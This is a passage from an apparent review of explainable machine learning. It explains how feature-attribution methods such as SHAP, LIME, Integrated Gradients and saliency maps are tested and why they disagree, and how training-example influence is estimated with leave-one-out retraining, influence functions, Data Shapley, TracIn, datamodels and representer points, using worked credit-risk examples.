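A more common approach is to test the scores against the model's behaviour. A deletion test removes features in order of importance, highest first, and records how quickly the output falls. An insertion test starts with an empty input and adds features in the same order, so the output should rise quickly if the scores are correct. Two related measures are comprehensiveness, the drop in output after removing the top features, and sufficiency, how well the top features alone preserve the output.

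Researchers still use such tests to evaluate new methods. In *CID*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2025) score a feature by comparing its values in altered cases that flip the model's decision with its values in those that don't. They use comprehensiveness and sufficiency to argue that their scores are more faithful than those of established methods.

The weakness of these tests is that the altered inputs are unlike anything the model was trained on. If an analyst covers half of a photograph with grey squares, the predicted probability of "dog" may fall because the dog's face is covered, or because the network was not trained on photographs full of grey squares. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) filled the removed regions from a blurred copy of the image to keep it closer to a real photograph. But a blurred region still shows colours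 and rough shapes, so the feature is only partly removed.

Hooker and colleagues proposed removing the top features from the data and retraining the model. This deals with the unfamiliar inputs, but the model being tested is no longer the original one. If a loan file records the same debt in two fields, a model retrained without the first field can use the second and lose no accuracy, even if the original model relied entirely on the first. Krishna, Han and colleagues also point out in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) that users of an explanation often cannot retrain the model.

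The way a test alters features can determine which method performs best. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (*Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, 2022) trained a neural network to predict life expectancy from 20 features of a country. For 100 cases, they altered the features that each method had scored lowest, which should barely change the prediction if the scores are correct. When they set these features to zero, LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input (each slope multiplied by the feature's value) did best. When they added random noise instead, plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the input, did best. A good result may therefore show only that the method and the test alter inputs in a similar way.

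### The disagreement problem

When the correct importance scores are unknown, an analyst can still hope that several methods will agree. Krishna and colleagues studied how often they do. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed at American companies, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. Nearly all of them thought that raw scores from different methods were not comparable, so they compared the top features and the order and signs of those features.

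The researchers turned these habits into six measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists. Sign agreement counts it only if its effect has the same direction in both, and signed rank agreement requires the same position and direction. The other two measures compare how the explanations order a chosen set of features.

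They then applied six methods to models for four datasets:

- **Defendants (COMPAS, 7 features):** For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the rank correlation was negative for multiple defendants, which means that one method tended to rank highly what the other ranked low.
- **Loan applicants (German Credit, 20 features):** Disagreement was generally stronger than for COMPAS, possibly because more features allow more possible orders.
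- **News articles:** Among the top 11 words, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs.
- **Photographs:** LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored patches of the image. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

Some of these measures are hard to interpret without knowing what values chance would produce. For COMPAS, Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of seven features. Any two sets of five must share at least three, so feature agreement cannot fall below 0.6, and random choices would average 0.71. For the news articles, 11 words were a quarter of the average text, so random orderings would have a rank agreement of about 0.02. A value just under 0.1 is therefore only slightly above chance.

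Random error is unlikely to be the main cause, because for sampling-based methods the researchers either increased the number of samples until the scores stabilized or used far more samples than earlier work had recommended.

### Do the methods answer different questions?

Han and colleagues offer the main reply to the disagreement problem. It rests on their proof, mentioned earlier, that eight methods all approximate the model f near a case x with a simpler model g, usually a weighted sum. Each method picks the g that makes

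the average of error(f, g) over variants of x

as small as possible. The methods differ in which variants they consider, called the neighbourhood, and in whether g should match the model's outputs or its slopes.

| Method | Variants of the case | g matches |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | Add noise that shrinks towards zero | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | Add noise to the features | Slopes |
| C-LIME, a version of LIME | Add noise to the features | Outputs |
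| Gradient × input | Shrink all features together, very slightly | Slopes |
| Integrated Gradients | Shrink all features together, by any amount down to zero | Slopes |
| LIME | Switch features on and off, with more weight on variants close to the case | Outputs |
| Kernel SHAP | Switch features on and off, with Shapley weights | Outputs |
| Occlusion | Single out one feature at a time | Outputs |

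Methods can disagree for this reason even when the model is easy to read. In the linear credit model from earlier, risk is 0.05, plus 0.01 per thousand of debt, minus 0.002 per thousand of income. An applicant who owes 10,000 and earns 60,000 has a risk of 0.03. Plain gradients score debt 0.01 and income −0.002, so debt is more important. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients scores debt 0.10 and income −0.12, so income is more important. Both describe the model correctly, but the gradients give the effect of one more thousand, while Integrated Gradients gives the effect of the whole amount.

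Han and colleagues confirmed this pattern with a linear model of life expectancy. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad recovered the model's weights, while LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input recovered the weights multiplied by the inputs. The disagreements over COMPAS fit the same pattern. Plain gradients agreed closely with SmoothGrad, as did gradient × input with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly.

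They also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. If the model is not itself a weighted sum, any weighted sum that fits it well in one neighbourhood must fit it badly in another. There is therefore no point in searching for the best explanation before specifying a neighbourhood.

This account explains much of the disagreement, but it doesn't show that the scores are faithful. Even the best weighted sum may approximate the model poorly. In the loan example, LIME's sum gave the applicant a risk of 0.87 instead of 0.90. The error could be much larger on a more irregular model, and readers can't tell how large it is from the list of scores.

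The account also helps only if one of the neighbourhoods matches the user's question. A rejected applicant probably wants to know about realistic changes, such as owing 5,000 less with the same job and income. But Integrated Gradients shrinks all her features together until her income is zero, and Kernel SHAP mixes her features with those of other people. Han and colleagues also state that Grad-CAM, DeepLIFT and some other popular methods do not fit the framework.

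*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them, with a setting that controls how much agreement to aim for. Agreement is convenient for users, but on its own it isn't evidence that the explanations are faithful to the model, since two methods can share the same error.

### LIME can disagree with itself

LIME creates its variants at random, so two runs on the same case can give different scores. In the loan example, the model's output is 0.20 with neither feature, 0.30 with income only, 0.50 with debt only and 0.90 with both. Suppose that each run uses only three of these four variants:

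| Variants used | Score for income | Score for debt |
|---|---|---|
| Both, neither, income only | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Both, neither, debt only | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Each weighted sum fits its three variants perfectly, but the two runs rank the features in opposite orders because no weighted sum can represent the joint effect of 0.30. If the model were itself a weighted sum, both runs would give the same scores.

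In practice, an analyst uses thousands of variants, which reduces the variation in the scores. But with many features, even thousands are a tiny fraction of the possible combinations. Han and colleagues add that, as far as they know, LIME software doesn't test the weighted sum on variants left out of the calculation, so the sum may fit only the variants used to calculate it. Deng and colleagues list several versions of LIME, including OptiLIME, S-LIME and BayLIME, that change the sampling to make the scores more stable.

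Even stable LIME scores would depend on the closeness weights described earlier. Randomness also affects newer methods. For example, the method by Conti and colleagues generates its altered cases at random. When they ran it 100 times on one case, its scores varied more than those of the older method they compared it with, so they averaged ten runs in their main tests.

### Saliency maps of randomised networks

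*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a minimum requirement for saliency maps. If a map explains what a network has learned, then destroying that learning should change the map.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" took trained image networks and replaced their weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting from the output. In a separate test, it trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of the labels. It then compared the saliency maps from both tests with those of the original networks.

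Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed considerably. Guided backpropagation failed, because its maps stayed almost the same however many layers were random. This method works like a plain gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, which makes the maps look cleaner. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines in an image without a trained model. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM's heat map by the guided backpropagation map, also failed.

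In one example using Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized. But the signs of the scores changed, and when the comparison included them, the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero. The outline survives because the formula multiplies each slope by the pixel's distance from the baseline. With a black baseline, bright pixels therefore tend to stand out even if the slopes are meaningless, and a viewer could easily mistake the map for an explanation of a trained network.

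#### Were the tests fair?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that guided backpropagation may have failed the sanity checks because of the images used. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only object, so a correct map should highlight it. A random network's map may also highlight it because there is nothing else to highlight.

They therefore designed tasks in which only part of the image mattered. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the espresso. In the examples they show, the maps from guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for an untrained one. Because the researchers had designed the task, they also knew what the correct map should look like, which is normally impossible to know.

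Binder and colleagues identify two problems with the randomisation test. First, a map of pure random noise scores very well, because two random maps don't resemble each other. The test therefore favours methods that produce noisy maps, such as plain gradients. Second, randomising a network from the output end leaves the early layers intact. If those layers don't respond to a patch of smooth water, for example, the water stays irrelevant however the later layers change, and a faithful map should still show this.

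They also found that guided backpropagation did much better than plain gradients and Integrated Gradients in an occlusion test, the reverse of the result in the randomisation test. This result isn't decisive, because occlusion tests have the weaknesses described above.

Deng and colleagues cite separate evidence against guided backpropagation: a proof by Nie and colleagues that the method partly reconstructs the input image and doesn't reflect the network's decision. Adebayo and colleagues say this proof holds under certain conditions, particularly for random weights, so it is compatible with the espresso example. The 2024 review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* still describes guided backpropagation as independent of the model, which seems too strong given Yona and Greenfeld's results.

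The findings for other methods look more secure. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the test and found that every method that left the gradients unmodified responded to random weights. Passing the test rules out a gross failure but doesn't show that a map is correct.

### Correlated features

The scores of correlated features depend on how the analyst replaces missing values, as the previous section showed. Correlated features also cause a problem when a bank retrains its model. Suppose again that two fields record almost the same debt. One month, training may produce a model that relies mostly on the first field, and the next month an equally accurate model that relies mostly on the second.

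*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. "Complete" here means that the ranking orders every pair of features, not that the scores add up to the output. A ranking faithful to the first model must put the first field on top, and one faithful to the second model must put the second field on top, but a stable ranking would have to be the same for both models.

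The paper also estimates how uneven the scores can become. For gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees built one after another, the ratio between the two features' scores is

1 / (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is their correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, one field scores about five times as much as its near-copy. The paper adjusts this formula to fit experiments better. For Lasso, a linear method that sets many weights to exactly zero, the ratio is infinite because one of the two fields gets no weight at all. In random forests, the imbalance shrinks as the number of trees grows.

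The proof has been checked by computer, but the theorem applies more narrowly in practice than the paper's title suggests. A ranking can still describe one model faithfully, which may be all an auditor of that model needs. The theorem mainly undermines claims about the world, such as "the first debt field is the best predictor of default".

One solution is to score groups of features instead of single features, so the two debt fields, which are near-copies, would share one score. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proposes this and proves that scores for single features can fail even for very simple functions with just one group of correlated features.

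### The impossibility theorem

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask whether a user can learn from the scores how the model would respond to a change in one feature. Their theorems cover methods that are both linear and complete, in the earlier sense that the scores add up. A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

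A simple example shows the problem. Suppose an applicant owes 30,000 and the baseline is no debt. Two credit models agree at both of these points but differ in between:

| Debt | Risk in model A | Risk in model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 20,000 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 25,000 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 30,000 (the applicant) | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If nothing else affects the risk, completeness requires the score for debt to be 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30 in both models. But paying off 5,000 would lower her risk in model A and raise it in model B, and she can't tell from the score which model produced it.

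The general theorem requires two assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously around the case, and some of the baseline data lie outside the range of changes that the user cares about. Second, the type of model is flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the case with straight-line segments elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size usually meet the second assumption.

Now imagine a user who looks only at the scores and decides between two possible behaviours, such as "risk rises with debt" and "risk falls with debt". Her specificity is the chance that she correctly accepts the first when it is true, and her sensitivity is the chance that she correctly chooses the second when that is true. Under the theorem,

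specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Flipping a coin achieves equality, with 0.5 for both. No way of reading the scores can guarantee a better result.

Both quantities describe the worst case over all models of the chosen type, so networks trained on real data might be better behaved than model B. To look beyond the worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for a family of simple curves with randomly drawn coefficients, the score's sign gives the wrong direction for the slope in 25% to 50% of the curves. They also ran experiments on eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images.

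For each dataset, the study trained ten networks and examined 20 cases. It moved a feature up and down by 10% of its range to measure the network's response. It then tested whether the scores could predict if raising the feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and if the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all experiments. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but no method was reliable everywhere. All of them were near chance on images.

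The image result deserves some caution because the experiment tested ten individual pixels per image, while people usually look at whole regions of a saliency map. The experiment also didn't include Grad-CAM, which scores regions. This concern applies less to the results for tables, because a person reading a credit explanation does look at single features.

Han and colleagues' theorem shows that an explanation must fail in some neighbourhood, which would be tolerable if that neighbourhood were always far from the case being explained. Bilodeau and colleagues show that SHAP and Integrated Gradients can fail right around that case, which limits how far Han and colleagues' account can defend these methods.

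The SHAP values are calculated correctly, and the 0.30 correctly describes how the applicant's risk differs from the baseline. But it is a mistake to read it as a prediction of what would happen if her debt changed. Bilodeau and colleagues found this mistake in a published study of cancer trials, in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patient survival. Low scores are also weak evidence for auditors. *Interpretable Deep Learning*, a 2020 Cambridge thesis, showed that developers can build models whose feature scores hide their reliance on a protected attribute such as race or sex.

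#### What remains possible

More recent theory supports this. According to *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025), an explanation of a single case reveals nothing about a complex model unless the developer also vouches that the model is simple or that the explanation stays stable for similar cases. The paper concludes that users need more than one explanation. In the example above, a second score at a debt of 25,000 would distinguish the two models, because debt scores 0.25 there in model A and 0.35 in model B.

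Bilodeau and colleagues identify some cases in which scores do work. If the model is linear, all the methods they tested recover its behaviour. Plain gradients are also reliable for sufficiently small changes, though a user may not know how small they must be.

For larger changes, they recommend running the model repeatedly on altered inputs. To find out whether a single feature matters, an analyst can try n random values within a distance δ of the current one. If the output never changes faster than a rate L, the chance of detecting an effect of size ε is at least

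1 − (1 − 2ε / Lδ)ⁿ.

With L = 1, five runs give about a 92% chance of detecting a 1% change in output when the feature changes by up to 5%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, reaching about 20,000 for ten features. Many practical questions need far fewer runs. To find out how the model would rate the applicant with 5,000 less debt, the bank only needs to enter the lower debt and run the model once.

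## How is the importance of a training example calculated?

Most sample importance methods are based on how a given output would differ if the model had not seen a particular training example. Developers can remove an example by retraining the model without it, so they don't need a substitute for the missing information, as they do with feature importance.

A very small model shows how the methods work. Suppose a bank wants to predict how much money it will lose when a borrower defaults, using four past losses of 1, 2, 3 and 10 thousand. The model has no features, so it predicts the same amount for every new loan. Training sets this amount to the mean of the four losses, 4 thousand, because the mean gives the smallest squared error. Here, "loss" means money, and "error" means the quantity that training minimises.

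### Leave-one-out retraining

The most direct method is to remove one record, retrain the model and compare the two models. Without the record of 10, the bank's model predicts 2 instead of 4, a change of −2. Without the record of 3, it predicts 4.33, a change of +0.33.

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, trace this method to statistical work by Cook and Weisberg in 1982. They define a record's leave-one-out influence on a new case as

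error on the case without the record − error on the case with the record.

A positive result marks the record as a proponent, and a negative result marks it as an opponent. Suppose three new loans end up costing the bank 2, 3 and 9. The record of 10 affects them as follows:

| Actual cost | Squared error with the 10 | Squared error without it | Influence of the 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0 | −4 |
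| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 25 | 49 | +24 |
| Total | 30 | 50 | +20 |

The same record is an opponent for the first loan and a proponent for the third. For the second, it moves the prediction from 2 to 4, but the error is 1 either way. The total measures the record's value to the model as a whole, judged only on these three loans. A record can therefore be valuable overall and still be the main reason for one bad prediction.

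Leave-one-out retraining takes a lot of computation, since a bank with 50,000 past borrowers would have to train 50,001 models. Its results are also affected by randomness in training. Neural networks usually start from random parameters and process the data in random order, so two models trained on the same records can give different predictions. This variation can hide the effect of one record, and halving the uncertainty by averaging over repeated runs takes four times as many models.

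The third weakness is that redundant examples can score zero even when they matter together. Suppose a model copies the outcome of the most similar past borrower, and the data contain two identical borrowers who defaulted. If either one is removed, the model can still copy the other, so both score zero, just as two fields recording the same debt did under feature removal. A group's effect can also be larger than the sum of its members' scores. Removing both the 2 and the 3 from the bank's records raises the prediction by 1.5, but their separate effects add up to only 1.

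Feldman and Zhang developed a faster version, which Hammoudeh and Lowd call downsampling. It trains many models on random subsets, each containing 70% of the data, and compares the average error of the models trained with a record to that of the models trained without it. Every model provides information about every record, so the method needs far fewer models. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs with 50,000 training images, Feldman and Zhang used 4,000 models. Averaging also reduces the effect of randomness, but the scores then describe the training procedure's average behavior, and any one model may differ.

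### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate the effect of removing an example without retraining. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted the technique from robust statistics, the study of how sensitive results are to unusual data. They ask how the parameters would change if a training example z counted slightly more. The answer is a derivative:

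change in parameters per unit of extra weight on z = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

Here, ∇L(z, θ) is the gradient of the training loss on z with respect to the parameters. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss curves as the parameters move. Removing one of n examples means changing its weight by −1/n, so the estimated change in the loss on a new case after removing z is

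(1/n) × ∇L(new case, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

A positive value marks a proponent, but signs vary between publications. Koh and Liang's basic formula measures the effect of adding weight to an example, so helpful examples have negative scores. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) gives a positive score to an example whose removal should lower the model's confidence in its prediction.

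In the bank's model, if the training loss is half the squared error, the gradient for a record is the prediction minus the record, and H is 1. The estimated change in the prediction after removing the 10 is therefore −(10 − 4)/4 = −1.5.

| Record removed | New prediction | True change | Influence estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | +1 | +0.75 |
| 2 | 4.67 | +0.67 | +0.50 |
| 3 | 4.33 | +0.33 | +0.25 |
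| 10 | 2 | −2 | −1.5 |

Each estimate has the right sign but is only three quarters of the true change, because the formula uses the curvature of all four records even though removing one also removes a quarter of the curvature. With 50,000 records, each estimate would be too small by only one part in 50,000.

The table also shows why outliers get the largest scores. The estimate is proportional to the gap between the record and the prediction. This gap is 6 for the record of 10 and 1 for the record of 3, so the 10 scores six times as much. Koh and Liang similarly show that in logistic regression, a common model for yes-or-no outcomes, examples with a high training loss have more influence.

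For a model that minimises squared error, this influence has no limit. If the largest record were 1,000 instead of 10, the mean would be 251.5. A model that predicted the median would give 2.5 in both cases. A high score may therefore indicate a typing error or a rare but genuine loss, and the score alone doesn't show which.

#### What the inverse Hessian does

H equals 1 for the four losses, so that example doesn't show its effect. Suppose the bank predicts the average of 1,000 records for car loans and the average of two records for boat loans. In each group, one record is 6 above the average, so both records have gradients of the same size. The influence estimate is a change of −0.006 in the car prediction if the car record is removed, and −3 in the boat prediction if the boat record is removed.

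This difference comes from the inverse Hessian, which Koh and Liang describe as measuring the "resistance" of the other training examples. A thousand car loans limit the change in the car prediction, but only one other boat loan limits the change in the boat prediction. The true effect of removing the boat record is −6, so the estimate is least accurate for the record with the largest effect.

Calculating H⁻¹ directly is too slow for models with many parameters, because the number of operations grows with p³, where p is the number of parameters. For a million parameters, p³ is 10¹⁸. Koh and Liang instead approximate the product of H⁻¹ and the new case's gradient without writing out H. They do this once per new case, then calculate each training example's gradient and multiply it by the result.

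For a logistic regression trained on 55,000 images of handwritten digits, the estimated changes closely matched those measured by retraining for the 500 most influential images. The theory assumes that the loss is smooth and bowl-shaped and that training has reached its minimum, conditions that neural networks generally don't meet. Even so, the correlation between estimated and measured changes was 0.86 for a network that had not finished training. That network had only 2,616 parameters, so the result is weak evidence about larger ones.

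### Influence without resemblance

The four losses illustrate the earlier distinction between influence and resemblance. For a new loan that costs 2, the most similar record is the 2, but the 10 has the most influence on the prediction. If the bank had a fifth record of exactly 4, removing it would not change the prediction, even for a new loan that also cost 4, because the other four already produce a prediction of 4.

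Koh and Liang found similar patterns in images. They trained a model to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s and examined one test image of a 7. According to the influence scores, many of the 7s in the training data were harmful, although comparing pixels alone would suggest that all of them were helpful. The model treated the harmful 7s as very different from the test image, so learning from them made it less confident that the test image was a 7.

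Another experiment showed that how closely a training image's influence tracks its visual similarity to the test image depends on the model. Two models correctly classified a photograph of a fish. For the first, a support vector machine that compared raw pixels, training images of similar-looking fish mostly helped and those of similar-looking dogs mostly hurt, while images that looked very different had almost no influence. For the second, the Inception network with only its last layer retrained, some of the most helpful training images were of dogs that looked nothing like the fish.

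### Data Shapley

Data Shapley measures an example's value for the whole model by averaging over training sets of every size. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, treat the n training examples as players in a game. They use the same Shapley formula as for features, but replace v(S) with V(S), the performance on test data of a model trained only on the examples in S. An example's value is the average improvement in performance from adding it to the training set, over all possible orders of adding the examples. They justify the formula with nearly the same axioms as for features.

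Averaging over subsets solves the problem of duplicates. Whichever of the two identical borrowers joins the training set first changes the prediction, and the second adds nothing, so on average each gets half the credit. Leave-one-out retraining measures only the effect of adding a borrower after all the others, so neither gets credit.

The same formula can explain a single output. Brandsæter and Glad (2020), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, use the prediction itself in place of performance. Their players are groups of records, such as all records from one period, because scores for thousands of single records are hard to interpret. They usually set the prediction of a model without data to 0. Treating each of the bank's records as a group of one gives:

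| Record | Leave-one-out effect on the prediction | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −0.83 |
| 2 | −0.67 | −0.22 |
| 3 | −0.33 | +0.39 |
| 10 | +2 | +4.67 |
| Sum | 0 | 4 |

The first column of scores gives the prediction with the record minus the prediction without it, so its signs are opposite to the changes caused by removal. The record of 3 has a negative score in that column but a positive Shapley value, because in a quarter of all orders it is added first and raises the prediction from 0 to 3, which outweighs its small downward effect when it is added later. Sample importance can also depend on a baseline, since if a model without data predicted 4 instead of 0, every Shapley value would fall by 1 and the record of 3 would score −0.61.

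Data values also depend on the learning method, the measure of performance and the other examples in the dataset. *Efficient computation and analysis of distributional Shapley values* (2020) calls it a fundamental limitation that the values apply only to one fixed dataset. The paper studies a variant that averages an example's value over many datasets that could have come from the same source.

An exact calculation for n examples requires training 2ⁿ models. Ghorbani and Zou's approximation puts the examples in random order, adds them one at a time and retrains after each addition. It stops each pass once the model performs about as well as one trained on the full dataset, and treats the remaining examples as adding nothing. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, the estimates usually settle after about n random orders, which still requires training up to n² models.

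Jia and colleagues found an exact formula for the importance of a training example in models that predict from the most similar past cases. Calculating it takes little more than sorting the examples by distance. They suggest using such a model as a stand-in for a more complex one.

### TracIn

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduces TracIn, which measures each example's effect during training. Training usually proceeds in small steps. If each step uses one example, we can record how much that step reduced the loss on the new case. An example's score is the sum of these reductions over all the steps that used it.

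Suppose the bank's model starts with a prediction of 0, and each record moves the prediction halfway towards itself. For a new loan that costs 9, one pass through the records gives:

| Record used | Prediction before and after | Reduction in squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 → 0.50 | 8.8 |
| 2 | 0.50 → 1.25 | 12.2 |
| 3 | 1.25 → 2.13 | 12.8 |
| 10 | 2.13 → 6.06 | 38.6 |

The scores add up to 72.4, the total fall in squared error from 81 to 8.6. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) therefore compares the method to Integrated Gradients, whose scores add up to the total change in the model's output.

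The record of 1 is a proponent here because it raised the prediction from 0. Under leave-one-out retraining it would be an opponent, because the model would predict 5 without it, and 5 is closer to 9 than 4 is. The score also depends on the order of the records. If the 10 had come first, the prediction would have been 5 when the model reached the 1, and the 1 would have lowered the prediction to 3.

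This exact version is impractical because developers would need to know the new case during training. Garima and colleagues therefore use checkpoints, copies of the parameters that developers save at intervals. The score becomes

Σ η × ∇L(z, θ) · ∇L(new case, θ),

summed over the checkpoints, where η is the step size. The product of the two gradients is positive if a step that improves the model on z would also improve it on the new case. This version ignores the order of the examples, which the researchers regard as an improvement in one sense, because the order would change in another training run.

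TracIn doesn't need the Hessian or a model whose loss has reached a minimum, and if two examples are identical, it gives each a score. But its results depend on the choice of checkpoints. Gradients are small late in training, and Garima and colleagues found that one checkpoint from the middle matched the step-by-step scores better than the last checkpoint did. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also warns that using only selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate.

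Outliers are a problem here too. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) reports an earlier finding that the method overestimates the influence of some outliers because their gradients are so large. GradCos, a related method that Zhang and colleagues list, compares only the directions of the two gradients and ignores their size.

### Datamodels

A datamodel is a weighted sum that predicts a model's output from a list of the examples in its training set. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, build one for a given input in three steps:

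1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, each containing, for example, half of it.
2. Train a model on each subset and record its output for the input.
3. Fit a weighted sum to the outputs, with one weight for each training example. A penalty sets many weights to zero, because most examples should not matter for any one input.

The bank's four records form six subsets of two. The subset {1, 2} predicts 1.5, for example, and {3, 10} predicts 6.5. All six predictions equal 4 plus an effect for each record in the subset, which is −1.5 for the 1, −1 for the 2, −0.5 for the 3 and 3 for the 10. The 10 has a larger effect here than in leave-one-out retraining because each record makes up a larger share of a smaller training set.

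For CIFAR-10, the simple sum's predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the actual average outputs of networks trained on new subsets. Ilyas and colleagues also used datamodels to choose which training images to remove. For about half of the test images, removing fewer than 200 training images, or 0.4% of the data, was enough to make the classification wrong. Changing the labels of 35 images had the same effect.

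The training images with the largest weights tended to resemble the test image. The researchers used this to find images that were in both the training and test data.

These results required training 300,000 networks, which takes about a week at the 40,000 a day that Ilyas and colleagues achieved on a machine with eight processors. But the same networks can be used for every test image. Like downsampling, a datamodel describes the training procedure, so the bank can't use it to explain why one particular trained model gave an unusual answer.

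### Representer points

Representer methods write a model's output as a sum of contributions from its training examples. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, do this for the last layer of a neural network. The earlier layers turn an input into a list of numbers h, and the last layer calculates the class scores from h. If training penalises large weights in the last layer with strength λ, and has reached a point where the loss no longer changes with those weights, then

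output for the new case = Σ αᵢ × (hᵢ · h_new).

The product hᵢ · h_new measures how similar the network's representations of the two cases are. The factor αᵢ is the derivative of the loss on example i with respect to the network's output for it, multiplied by −1/(2λn). It's close to zero for examples that the network fits well.

The bank's model has no features, so all records are equally similar and h is always 1. If a penalty with λ = 0.5 lowers the prediction from 4 to 2, the records with values 1, 2, 3 and 10 contribute −0.25, 0, 0.25 and 2, which add up to the prediction.

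Yeh and colleagues call training examples with positive contributions excitatory and those with negative contributions inhibitory. For example, one network misclassified an antelope as a deer. The strongest inhibitory examples for "antelope" were photographs of antelopes with other animals, labeled as the other animals. These labels had trained the network not to predict "antelope".

The method retrains only the last layer of an existing network, keeping the network's outputs close to the original ones. This took less than a minute in a CIFAR-10 test. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) describes the method as more numerically stable than influence functions, but notes that it uses only the final layer's representation, so it can miss what training changed elsewhere in the network.

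#### A common form for the scores

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2023), in *Sample Based Explanations via Generalized Representers*, ask which sample importance scores satisfy a set of reasonable axioms:

- Self-explanation: an example with no effect on its own prediction has no effect on any other.
- Symmetric zero: if two examples each affect their own predictions and the first has no effect on the second, the second has no effect on the first.
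- Symmetric cycle: for any loop of examples, multiplying the scores around the loop gives the same result in both directions.
- Continuity: a tiny change in the new case cannot make a score jump.
- Irreducibility: for any group of examples, the table of their scores on each other has a determinant that is not negative.

They prove that scores satisfy all five if and only if they have the form

score = αᵢ × K(xᵢ, x).

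The first factor is the training example's global importance, which is the same for every new case. The second is a kernel, which measures the similarity between the example and the new case. A sixth axiom, efficiency, requires the scores to add up to the model's output. For some models, this is only approximately possible.

Several methods calculate a training example's importance to a new case by multiplying a weight for the example by its similarity to the new case. Representer points use this product directly. Influence functions also use it when they explain the model's output rather than its loss, with a similarity that combines the gradients of the two cases with the inverse Hessian. TracIn adds up several such products, one for each checkpoint. Data Shapley does not use this form because it values examples for the model as a whole rather than for a particular new case.

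In this formula, a training example's influence depends on similarity as the model measures it, which can differ greatly from what a person sees. Even a perfect match contributes nothing if its global importance is zero.

The axioms allow many choices for both factors, so they don't identify a single best method. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that continuity and irreducibility mainly serve a mathematical purpose. The symmetric cycle axiom is harder to justify intuitively than the Shapley axioms, so the theorem is more useful for comparing methods than for choosing one.

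To compare scoring methods, researchers removed the training examples with the most negative scores, up to 10% of the data, and retrained small networks. If the scores are correct, the output for the test case should rise. On a dataset of toxic comments, the average rise was 1.59 for TracIn and 0.26 for influence functions, against 0.15 for random removal. On CIFAR-10, influence functions did slightly better than TracIn (3.02 against 2.84). For the text, influence functions used only the last layer, which probably explains much of the difference.

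### What are the scores used for?

Finding mislabelled records is the most common test of these methods. A person can't check every record, so the scores determine which to check first. Koh and Liang reversed the labels of 10% of the emails in a spam dataset and ranked each email by its influence on the model's loss for that same email. A mislabelled email tends to score highly because the model learns the opposite label from the other emails, and fits the wrong one mainly because that email is in the training set. Checking emails in this order found the errors faster than checking those with the highest training loss first.

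Garima and colleagues ran a similar test on CIFAR-10. More than 80% of the mislabelled images were in the first 20% of TracIn's ranking, compared with less than 50% for influence functions and representer points. All three methods used only the network's last layer. Ghorbani and Zou checked the examples with the lowest Shapley values first. This found errors earlier than using leave-one-out scores, which were no better than random checking for two of three models. In all these experiments the researchers planted the errors, and real labelling mistakes may follow other patterns.

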